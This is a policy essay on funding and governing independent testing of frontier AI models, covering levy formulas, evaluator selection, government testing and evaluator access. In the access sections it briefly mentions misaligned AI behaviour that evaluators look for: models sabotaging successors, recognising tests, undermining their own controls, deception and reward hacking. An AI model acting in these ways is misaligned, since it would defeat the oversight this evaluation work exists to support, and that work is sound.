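If the budget were $100 million a year and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta divided it equally, each would pay $25 million. If they divided it in proportion to the upper end of their capital spending plans for 2026, Amazon would pay $29.7 million, Alphabet $27.7 million, Microsoft $23.0 million and Meta $19.6 million. The differences are modest because the four companies plan to spend similar amounts.

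The differences are much larger when the group includes a developer that rents its computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion (Li, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*, 2026), almost twice the $64.6 billion that Meta (2026) reported. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion and Meta's was $34.9 billion. The table adds a hypothetical third developer with quarterly revenue of $15 billion and capital spending of $1 billion.

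| Developer | Equal shares | By total revenue | By capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $33.3 million | $61.6 million | $58.9 million |
| Meta | $33.3 million | $31.2 million | $40.0 million |
| Invented developer that rents | $33.3 million | $7.2 million | $1.1 million |

Equal shares make sense if each developer needs about the same amount of testing. A dangerous model from a small company may take as much work to examine as one from Alphabet. But equal shares could ruin a small developer. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. An equal share of $33.3 million would be twice the annual revenue of a company that had just crossed that threshold.

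Dividing the levy in proportion to total revenue protects small companies, but it charges large ones for businesses that have little to do with frontier models. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Xinhua. Counting only revenue from AI services would charge some developers too little. In the same quarter, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called its first frontier model, but it earned only about $1.5 billion outside advertising. A levy on AI revenue would collect little from a company like Meta, even though an evaluator would want to test its newly released model.

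A mixed formula would avoid the worst of these results. If the three developers split $30 million equally and $70 million by total revenue, Alphabet would pay $53.1 million, Meta $31.8 million and the invented developer $15.1 million. Using development costs instead of revenue would be better still, because it would exclude most of the advertising business. None of the plans for a testing fund sets out such a formula.

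A fixed budget gives evaluators a steadier income than a percentage rate, but it exposes developers to the risk that others won't pay. If four companies owed $25 million each and one went bankrupt, the other three would owe $33.3 million each unless the fund had reserves to cover the shortfall. Kalkar and colleagues anticipate this and want the law to require payment in advance, sufficient reserves, and detailed rules on refunds, unused money and insolvency.

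### Workload bands and sliding scales

Kalkar and colleagues would set each developer's fee partly by the amount of evaluation work its models are likely to need. Before the work began, the fund would place the developer in a band based on its model families, how often it made important changes to them, the access evaluators needed, and the complexity of the assessment.

They give no prices, but invented ones show how the bands might work. If evaluating a new model family cost $5 million and evaluating an important update cost $1 million, a developer that planned one new family and five updates would pay $10 million for the year. A developer that planned only one new family would pay $5 million, even if it were the larger company.

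Frequent releases would increase the total a developer pays in these fees. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between models at the leading developers, or about six releases a year. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, so evaluators would have to review their work whenever the developer released an update. A charge based on workload follows the cost of these evaluations more closely than one based on capital spending.

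Charging an extra fee for important updates also gives developers a reason to describe a change as minor, so someone else would have to decide what counts as important. The U.S. House of Representatives bill addresses a similar problem by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It leaves the detailed criteria to an official in the Commerce Department. A fund could use similar criteria to decide when an extra fee was due.

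Charging for access is riskier, because a developer would have a financial reason to limit it if it paid more when evaluators examined its training records or interviewed its staff. The fund could avoid this by setting the fee band according to what the evaluation required, regardless of what the developer was willing to provide. It could also charge more for missing or disorganized records, which would reward developers that kept good ones.

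If the bill rose whenever an evaluator found something worth following up, the developer would have a reason to discourage further questions. Fixing the bands in advance also removes this incentive. Kalkar and colleagues would treat additional assessments separately, with an independently approved scope and budget.

Kalkar and colleagues would combine the workload bands with a sliding scale like the International Accord's, so that smaller firms paid less. But a small developer with a complicated, risky model could fall in a high workload band and near the bottom of the scale. If it paid less than the cost of its evaluation, larger developers or taxpayers would have to make up the difference. Kalkar and colleagues do not say how large that subsidy should be.

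A levy could use the FRONTIER Act's two size classes as a simple fee scale. If four large developers and six very large ones funded a $100 million budget, and each large developer paid $1 million, each very large developer would pay $16 million. A company that moved just over the threshold would owe $15 million more, which might lead some companies to delay spending or argue about their accounts. A levy could avoid this jump by applying the higher rate only to spending above the threshold, the way income tax brackets work.

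### Charges on computing power, chips, data and tokens

Charging for the inputs to AI, or for its use, would reach a different set of companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options by who would pay. Data center operators, their investors and cloud providers would pay taxes on electricity, water, buildings or cloud computing. Chip importers, chip exporters and data center operators would pay chip taxes. Model makers, online platforms and data brokers would pay data taxes, and AI companies and their business customers would pay taxes on tokens or revenue.

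Taxes on chips and cloud computing would partly solve the problem of developers that rent computing power, because data center owners could pass the cost on to them. But unless the law made exceptions, the taxes would also fall on universities modeling the climate and hospitals analyzing scans. A levy that applied only above a high threshold of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, would exempt those users.

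A tax on profits would miss some of the most important developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so do not pay federal corporate income tax. A charge on revenue, development costs or computing power would reach them.

The catalogue's summary lists many reasons for taxing AI, including raising revenue, making data centers bear the costs they impose on nearby communities, and discouraging layoffs and speculative investment. It does not list paying for model testing. One of the 34 options, expanding the Universal Service Fund, would use an existing earmarked charge, but that money is set aside for access to phone and internet service.

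The most detailed federal proposal for a token tax is a bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced in the summer of 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). When unemployment is 5% or lower, a major AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

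This tax would raise far more than anyone has requested for a testing fund. A company with $20 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $600 million, well above the $370 million that a 0.05% charge on capital spending could raise from all four companies in the earlier table. It would owe more only if its tokens were worth over $30 billion, which might happen if it gave many away or used them internally, depending on the law's valuation rules. One-sixth of the $600 million would cover a $100 million testing budget. But tying the rate to unemployment, which makes sense for a jobs program, would make the income rise and fall for reasons unrelated to testing.

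Other proposals in Congress focus on workers or on sharing AI's wealth. According to Osmonbekov, Senator Ron Wyden has proposed changing the tax treatment of AI data centers and adding an excise tax, with part of the money going to workers displaced by AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on their data centers' energy use and investing the proceeds in workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a share in the companies.

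A 2023 proposal by Sammet and Wale is more closely related to safety. They wrote it for a hackathon on ways to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. They wanted to tax the training of large models while barely taxing narrower systems, such as medical image classifiers. The simplest version of their formula sets the tax at *c* × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), *D* is the amount of training data in bytes, and *c* is a constant that the authorities would set for each type of data.

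The proposal's example is a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, with a target tax of $1 billion. Parameters multiplied by bytes come to about 7.9 × 10^24, so *c* would be roughly 1.3 × 10^-16 dollars. Doubling both the parameters and the data would quadruple the tax. The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by data, so for these models the proposal is close to a tax on computing power. Anyone who trained the model further would pay for the additional data, which stops developers from avoiding the tax by training in small steps.

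To discourage training, Sammet and Wale chose a tax of about 200 times what they assumed a training run would cost. A testing fund would need a much lower rate, because a tax that stopped large training runs would also end the fund's income. They concede that companies could not be taxed retroactively for large models they had already trained. A fund on this basis would therefore collect nothing for the initial training of models already in use, although those models might still need testing. One commenter questioned the comparison with carbon taxes, which apply to a huge number of polluters whose individual harm is roughly proportional to their emissions. A single frontier training run might carry much more risk than its size suggests.

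Sammet and Wale would spend the money on social programs, AI safety research or both. They mention research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on making models more reliable and easier to understand. Some of that work might produce better tests, but they do not set aside money for independent evaluation. Neither does the token tax bill, nor do the three senators' proposals, as Osmonbekov describes them. A legislature could reserve part of any of these taxes for testing, but it would be adding a new purpose.

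### What the money would buy

There is little evidence on what frontier evaluations cost, and the available figures measure different things. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, not counting the investigators' pay. The $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest over five years comes to about $400 million a year combined. That is more than a 0.05% charge would raise from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, and it would support evaluators inside a single developer. However, the money is for capacity, so the total is a poor guide to the price of any one evaluation.

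As a rough estimate, a fund that tested the models of five developers, each releasing six models a year (the average that Kalkar and colleagues cite), would carry out 30 evaluations a year. A budget of $100 million would allow about $3.3 million for each evaluation, and a budget of $370 million about $12.3 million. If every evaluation used as much computing as METR's investigation, the credits would cost $12 million in total, leaving staff as the main expense under either budget.

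If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, a guess that allows for high salaries in AI, the remaining $88 million of the smaller budget would pay for 176 people, and the larger budget for about 716. The smaller team would fit Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate based on medical device regulation, and the larger one their estimate based on aviation. Their highest estimate, 1,250 to 2,000 people based on nuclear cybersecurity, would cost about $640 million to $1 billion a year on the same assumptions.

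These sums depend heavily on pay. The British aviation and nuclear regulators that the Ada Lovelace Institute used as benchmarks have revenue of no more than about £140,000 per member of staff, so a public body might need much less than $500,000 per person. With that budget, however, it might struggle to hire anyone who could work for a frontier developer. The number of evaluations is also uncertain, since some updates would need only a brief check, while a serious incident could occupy a team for months.

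On these assumptions, $100 million a year would support a serious testing program, though not the most heavily staffed version. The 0.05% rate could raise more than that in 2026, but Koivula and Tlaie derived it from what companies spend on building and compared it only with the fees for financial audits. A legislature could better justify setting a budget for the first two or three years, requiring the fund to publish the cost of each evaluation, and using those figures to set later charges.

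## Who would choose and pay the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed rules for spending a testing fund. A committee would oversee the choice of evaluator, a fund administrator would pay the evaluator, and the developer under review would control neither decision. The best evidence that such rules make auditors more honest comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India, but that experiment also introduced unannounced checks and extra pay for accuracy. A government could instead do the testing itself, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

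### One evaluation from bid to payment

Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, if the law required an outside test before release of whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, only organizations already designated for that kind of work could bid. The oversight body would grant designations by category, so a group qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test hacking ability. For now, it would assess applicants on technical skill, knowledge of the field and documented quality controls, because nobody has yet settled how to certify AI evaluators or validate many of their methods. A small group could meet the quality-control requirement with written protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest. If no single organization had all the necessary expertise, several could bid together, with one accountable for the result.

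Each bid would be a pre-evaluation plan stating the question, the model version, its intended use, the people it might affect, the proposed methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. For the hacking test, the plan might say which practice networks the model would attack, how many attempts it would get and what would count as a success. The evaluator would put the plan on record before testing and would have to justify any later change. This would make it harder to quietly drop an awkward test or change the threshold for success after seeing the results.

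An allocation committee would oversee the award. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they had one. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that had passed a review of technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, because the cheapest bidder may be the one that plans to do the least. Bidders' records in past quality reviews would also count. Developers, bidders and suppliers could comment on the technical side of the request for proposals but could not vote on the award.

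If several bidders qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. Kalkar and colleagues would allow either. Under rotation, an evaluator would get its turn regardless of performance, so it would have no need to please anyone but also little reason to excel. A competition would reward good work, but the committee would decide what counts as good, so evaluators might learn to write the kind of plan the committee likes.

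The developer could object to its assigned evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but it could not request a more lenient one.

The evaluator would collect its fee in stages, for example after finishing data collection, delivering evidence that others could inspect, and submitting the final assessment. It would be paid only if it used certified staff and followed its plan. Its fee would not rise for a favorable result or for finding extra failures. Kalkar and colleagues would also keep the findings from the administrator, in case knowing them affected its impartiality.

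This last rule is hard to enforce without reading the evaluator's work to check that it followed its plan. The oversight body, which would receive the full report, could do the checking and tell the administrator only whether to pay. Paying in stages also has a weakness, because a developer that was slow to hand over records could delay the evaluator's income. Kalkar and colleagues would treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid result, so the contract could count such a report as finished work and require payment for it.

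The developer could then correct the problems or dispute the findings. In a technical dispute, the administrator would choose a panel of other designated evaluators who had taken no part in the original work. Separately, the oversight body would review randomly selected evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It could make an evaluator redo unsupported work at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would get no new assignments and could lose its designation.

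### How the fund would divide its money

Most of the five accounts in Kalkar and colleagues' fund would come with conditions on how the administrator could spend the money.

| Account | What it would pay for | Conditions on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Ordinary evaluations | Spending matches the expertise and monitoring each job needs |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident response and reviews of disputed findings | Documented risks or gaps in evidence trigger payment, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator can veto it |
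| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests, reusable methods and better access to information | Grants are open and time-limited, and everyone can use the results on equal terms |
| Public reporting | Reports on the combined findings | The reports cover findings in aggregate |
| Administration and oversight | The registry, assignments, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews | None specified |

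The reserve matters most for reliability, because without it an administrator near the end of its annual budget would have to choose between checking a doubtful result and testing a new model. An evaluator that depended on the grants account might hesitate to criticize the office that awarded the grants, so Kalkar and colleagues would keep grant decisions separate from decisions on designation and contracts.

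The main regulatory precedents for these proposals do less to change who chooses the reviewer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) charges US public companies for supervising their auditors, but the companies still hire those auditors. Drug companies' user fees help pay the Food and Drug Administration's own staff to review trial results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, but it may also let the firm choose the reviewer. The British arrangement is the closest to a testing fund, although the FCA orders these reviews case by case.

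### Other ways to take the choice from developers

Koivula and Tlaie would let the nonprofit that ran their voluntary fund select and pay the assessors. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They would also have to use approved methods, which the fund would update as the technology changed. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must. There would also be a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere.

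These rules are much less detailed than Kalkar and colleagues'. They cover who could be on the list but not how the nonprofit would pick from it or on what terms it would pay. Industry, academics and nonprofits would help write the eligibility requirements, so developers would have some say in who could examine them. Rotation would stop any one assessor from growing too close to a client, but the assessors as a group could still grow too close to the industry.

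Stein and colleagues argue that who should choose the evaluator depends on the test. If the risks are grave or poorly understood, or the information is secret, they think a public body should do the work or appoint specialists to do it. For other tests, they give more weight to efficiency, and the job can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access, or can build them quickly. They also divide each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, so different organizations could handle different stages.

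Like an evaluator hired by Kalkar and colleagues' administrator, a specialist appointed by a public body would not owe the job to the company under review. But a government agency could more easily arrange security clearances and share secret information about, say, biological weapons. Stein and colleagues also note that public appointment has the drawback of inflexible tendering. A fund that had to collect and screen plans, compare prices and hear objections would be inflexible too. If a developer released a model every two months, a six-week contest would leave very little time for testing.

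Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts under framework agreements, which settle the general terms in advance so that appointments go faster. A fund could similarly hold the full competition once a year, then assign each new model to an evaluator that had already passed the screening. The evaluation plan would be less tailored to each model than one written for that model alone, although the evaluator could still file a short plan before each test.

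### Evidence that independence improves findings

Few studies test whether auditors report more accurately when the company under review neither chooses nor pays them. Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, including payment by insurers, pools run by a regulator, payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, industry-wide levies and mixtures of these. Its contributors thought that in some cases even a small levy could greatly expand the field. They were most interested in payment by insurers or regulators, and argued that insurers have a strong financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. But they found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and recommended further research rather than a particular model.

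The one empirical study they cite as an exception, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes a two-year experiment on factory audits, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

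Gujarat's rules already included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed recertification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. The system still produced bad information. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them. A legislature that adopted accreditation and rotation but let developers hire their own evaluators would be copying much of a system that failed.

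The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by these repeat visits.

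Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, and the regulator gave them a reason to by reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

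The experiment is strong evidence for the package as a whole, but Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and accuracy pay. They have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves.

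An Italian reform gives a somewhat cleaner test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Until 2011, mayors appointed the auditors who checked their towns' accounts, according to an earlier abstract of Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*. Italy then introduced random assignment in stages, so towns that had switched could be compared with towns that had not yet. Vannutelli (2022) found that the reform broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and that towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved because their capacity to raise taxes grew. These results measure how towns behaved, and only indirectly how accurate the auditors were.

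The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, but they also grew with the auditors' expertise. Vannutelli suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information, since an auditor with no ties to a town may also know less about it. The same could happen in AI testing, where an evaluator from outside the developers' circle might be unbiased but fail to elicit a model's capabilities.

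That is the main reason for caution in applying the Gujarat results to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar answer. AI evaluators can rerun an identical copy of a model, which in some ways makes repetition easier, but the result depends heavily on how skillfully they prompt it and what tools they give it. If one evaluator finds a dangerous ability and another does not, the second may be honest but less skilled. This uncertainty about the right answer makes it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy.

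Repeat tests would still catch careless or invented work, but Kalkar and colleagues do not say how often the fund should order them. In Gujarat, auditors knew that one in five of their visits would be checked. If a fund ran 30 evaluations a year and fully repeated 20% of them, it would pay for 36. On a budget of $100 million, that would leave about $2.8 million for each evaluation instead of $3.3 million. Repeating only the most important parts would cost less.

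I would be more confident in a fund that combined independent assignment with frequent repeat tests than in one that only pooled the money.

### A small field with close ties

A fund may have few evaluators to choose from. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. It counted more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The field has probably grown since then, but a $370 million fund could pay for roughly 700 evaluators, which may be more than the whole field employed at the start of the year. If the fund started at that size, much of its money might go to raising the salaries of people who already do this work.

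The shortage would also weaken the rules on assignment. Suppose only three organizations could test models for biological weapons risks. If one had a conflict of interest and another was busy, the third would face no competition, and there would be no prices to compare. A rotation would bring each organization back to the same developer every third turn. Developers' objections could further reduce the number of available evaluators, because many experienced evaluators have worked for them or their rivals and would often have a real conflict.

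Kalkar and colleagues answer that the fund should help the field grow, through grants for training and new evaluators, and that requirements should phase in as methods mature. They would also let small specialists work as subcontractors. This seems right, but it will take years, so a new fund could require fewer evaluations at first and concentrate on the most dangerous abilities.

Growth alone would not loosen the social ties between evaluators and developers' staff. Those ties could create what the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, calls a "monoculture". In that case, a committee could assign evaluators without involving any developer and still get people who overlook the same problems.

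The proposed remedies work best on financial ties. Evaluators would have to stand aside if they or their immediate family held shares in the company, and evaluation firms could not sell advice to companies they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, though a strict one, such as two years, would keep out some of the people who best understand how developers build their models. To counter shared assumptions, Kalkar and colleagues want teams with a wider range of expertise, and proficiency tests hidden among evaluators' ordinary work, an idea from forensic science. They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and leave that problem to further research.

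Developers could also influence the fund itself. Kalkar and colleagues' rules would give them no vote on awards but would let them comment on what a request for proposals should cover. A developer might argue that testing a model without its safeguards was unnecessary. If the administrator agreed, the evaluation would be narrower, however independent the evaluator was.

Kalkar and colleagues' main defense is to keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. Koivula and Tlaie rely on an independent nonprofit and on balancing advice from industry and civil society. This defense is weaker, particularly when the companies can stop contributing. Either fund could also publish developers' comments on each request for proposals, so outsiders could see which comments had changed the test.

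### Government testing instead of a private pool

Khan (2026) questions whether the United States needs a private market of assessors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, she examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. OpenAI wanted CAISI, the federal testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before release and to certify private assessors who would examine developers periodically.

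Khan points out that private assessors are most useful when there is too much work for the government to handle, which is why the US government's cloud security program, FedRAMP, uses them. She argues that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. It would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor, and keep the work close to classified information.

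A pooled fund would also address the payment conflict, so that part of her argument counts mainly against letting developers hire their own auditors. Speed is the better argument against a fund, because CAISI already tests models, while most of the bodies a statutory pool needs do not yet exist.

Government testing would also face a shortage of experts. Khan says that one draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, whose main constraints would be competing with industry for scarce experts and building classified computing facilities. Many recruits would come from the developers, since few other places teach the necessary skills. She therefore wants rules on recusal and waiting periods, similar to those for private evaluators.

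Developers could shape the government's methods as well. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but wants it to keep the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. Otherwise a company's preferred test would gain the authority of a government finding.

Another problem arises when the tester is also a party to the dispute. In June 2026, the federal government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that there was "no neutral way to settle it". An evaluator independent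 only of the company would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic also doubted the government's judgment. A panel of outside evaluators with security clearances and money from a protected reserve could have repeated the test.

Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. Their fuller report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate part of the experiment in which recently retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections at some plants. Inspections rose from about two to four a year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations. In a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

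This suggests that extra testing may change little if the results have no consequences, though it does not show that private auditors are better than public ones. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. A private evaluator working for a fund would have the same problem if the law attached no consequences to its findings.

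For now, the case for government testing is strongest where the work involves secret information or the gravest risks. Stein and colleagues would assign similar work to public bodies and their appointed specialists. A pooled fund could begin with repeat tests and disputed findings, where a second opinion from outside the government is most valuable, and take on routine evaluations as more evaluators qualify. Khan also considers a hybrid reasonable, because the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally.

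## What access the evaluator would get

Even if a fund pays an evaluator well, the developer still controls the model, its records, the staff who can explain them and often, as in METR's investigation, the computing credits. A fund could buy credits instead, but that would return part of the levy to the company under review, and the fund could not raise that company's usage limits. Developers can also weaken a test without refusing it. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that some developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results very quickly.

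Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would leave them to the courts, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Under the voluntary arrangements of late 2026, the developer makes the final decision.

### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, as a customer would. White-box access lets the evaluator study the model's internal workings, and gray-box access falls between the two. Evaluators may also need information from outside the model.

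| Access | What an evaluator could find out |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | What the released model can do, and which dangerous requests it refuses |
| A version with few safeguards | What the model could do if someone got around its safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model considered deceiving its users or noticed that it was in a test |
| Logits, activations and gradients | Whether the model's internal processing matches its visible reasoning |
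| Training records and earlier versions | When a behavior first appeared, and whether training rewarded it |
| Logs of use inside the company | What AI agents did in ordinary work, and whether monitoring caught it |
| Staff and internal policies | Whether the company follows its own procedures |
| Offices and security systems | How easily someone could steal the model |
| Usage data and incident reports | What harm the model causes after release |

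According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists logits, activations and gradients as examples of adequate access, along with reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment, activations are the numbers it computes on the way to those scores, and gradients measure how its output would shift if its internal values changed slightly. A company that has signed the code can go without an outside evaluator if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

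Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses some of the worst risks. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could sabotage its successor during that time. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the deeper evaluation itself, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

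Many tests need less access. Stein and colleagues think that ordinary black-box access is enough to run a standard benchmark, and that evaluators can develop new tests on similar models or data. Attempts to make a model misbehave may require gray-box or white-box access, and studies of a model's effects on people may require anonymized usage data.

An evaluator can also review a developer's own safety case. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out. When it later reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites. A reviewer can find gaps in the argument this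 way, but it has to trust the developer's answers unless it can also inspect the records behind them.

An evaluator cannot request the logs of an incident it has never heard of. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate independent verification organizations, point out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them. A right to request records would not solve this unless evaluators also had a list of incidents or could look for incidents themselves.

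### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but for an outside organization. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a comparable pledge on September 12. The idea quickly gained support across the industry. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to posts by Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

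The letter asks developers to admit several organizations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. It also says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that condition because it is a large customer of Anthropic.

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI on access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can see that information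 and publish their conclusions. But Kalkar and colleagues find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague, because it doesn't specify who decides what is enough.

OpenAI began with a smaller pilot. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. They would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The company's protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees and conflicts of interest.

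Two of the four have described their part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

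These questions are useful, but the pilot gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he pledged. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI instead presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord. That promise is easier to keep, since Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge by its signatories to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

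Scoped access is most limiting when an evaluator finds something unexpected, because the evaluator may have to renegotiate the scope to see another team's records that an employee might be able to open the same afternoon. Time and staff are also limits. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors, twice the size of Apollo's team. Before the pilot, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

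### How the proposals would secure access

Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have "sufficient access" without putting intellectual property or the model's weights at risk. They suggest secure sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an assessor could run tests without taking the model away, and encrypted analysis, which can answer some questions about data without revealing the data itself. Encrypted analysis works best when the evaluator knows in advance what to ask, but an investigator looking for unfamiliar behavior in agents' logs has to read them.

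Both methods make it safer to grant access but do not require developers to grant it. The closest Koivula and Tlaie's plan comes to enforcement is a protected channel for reporting interference, but they do not say who would receive the reports or whether refusing a request would count as interference.

Kalkar and colleagues give much more attention to who decides on access. Under their scheme, the evaluator's pre-evaluation plan would state what information it needed and where, how and for how long it would see it. The oversight body would then judge whether the request was proportionate to the question and the risk. They borrow this test from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that their requests are necessary and proportionate.

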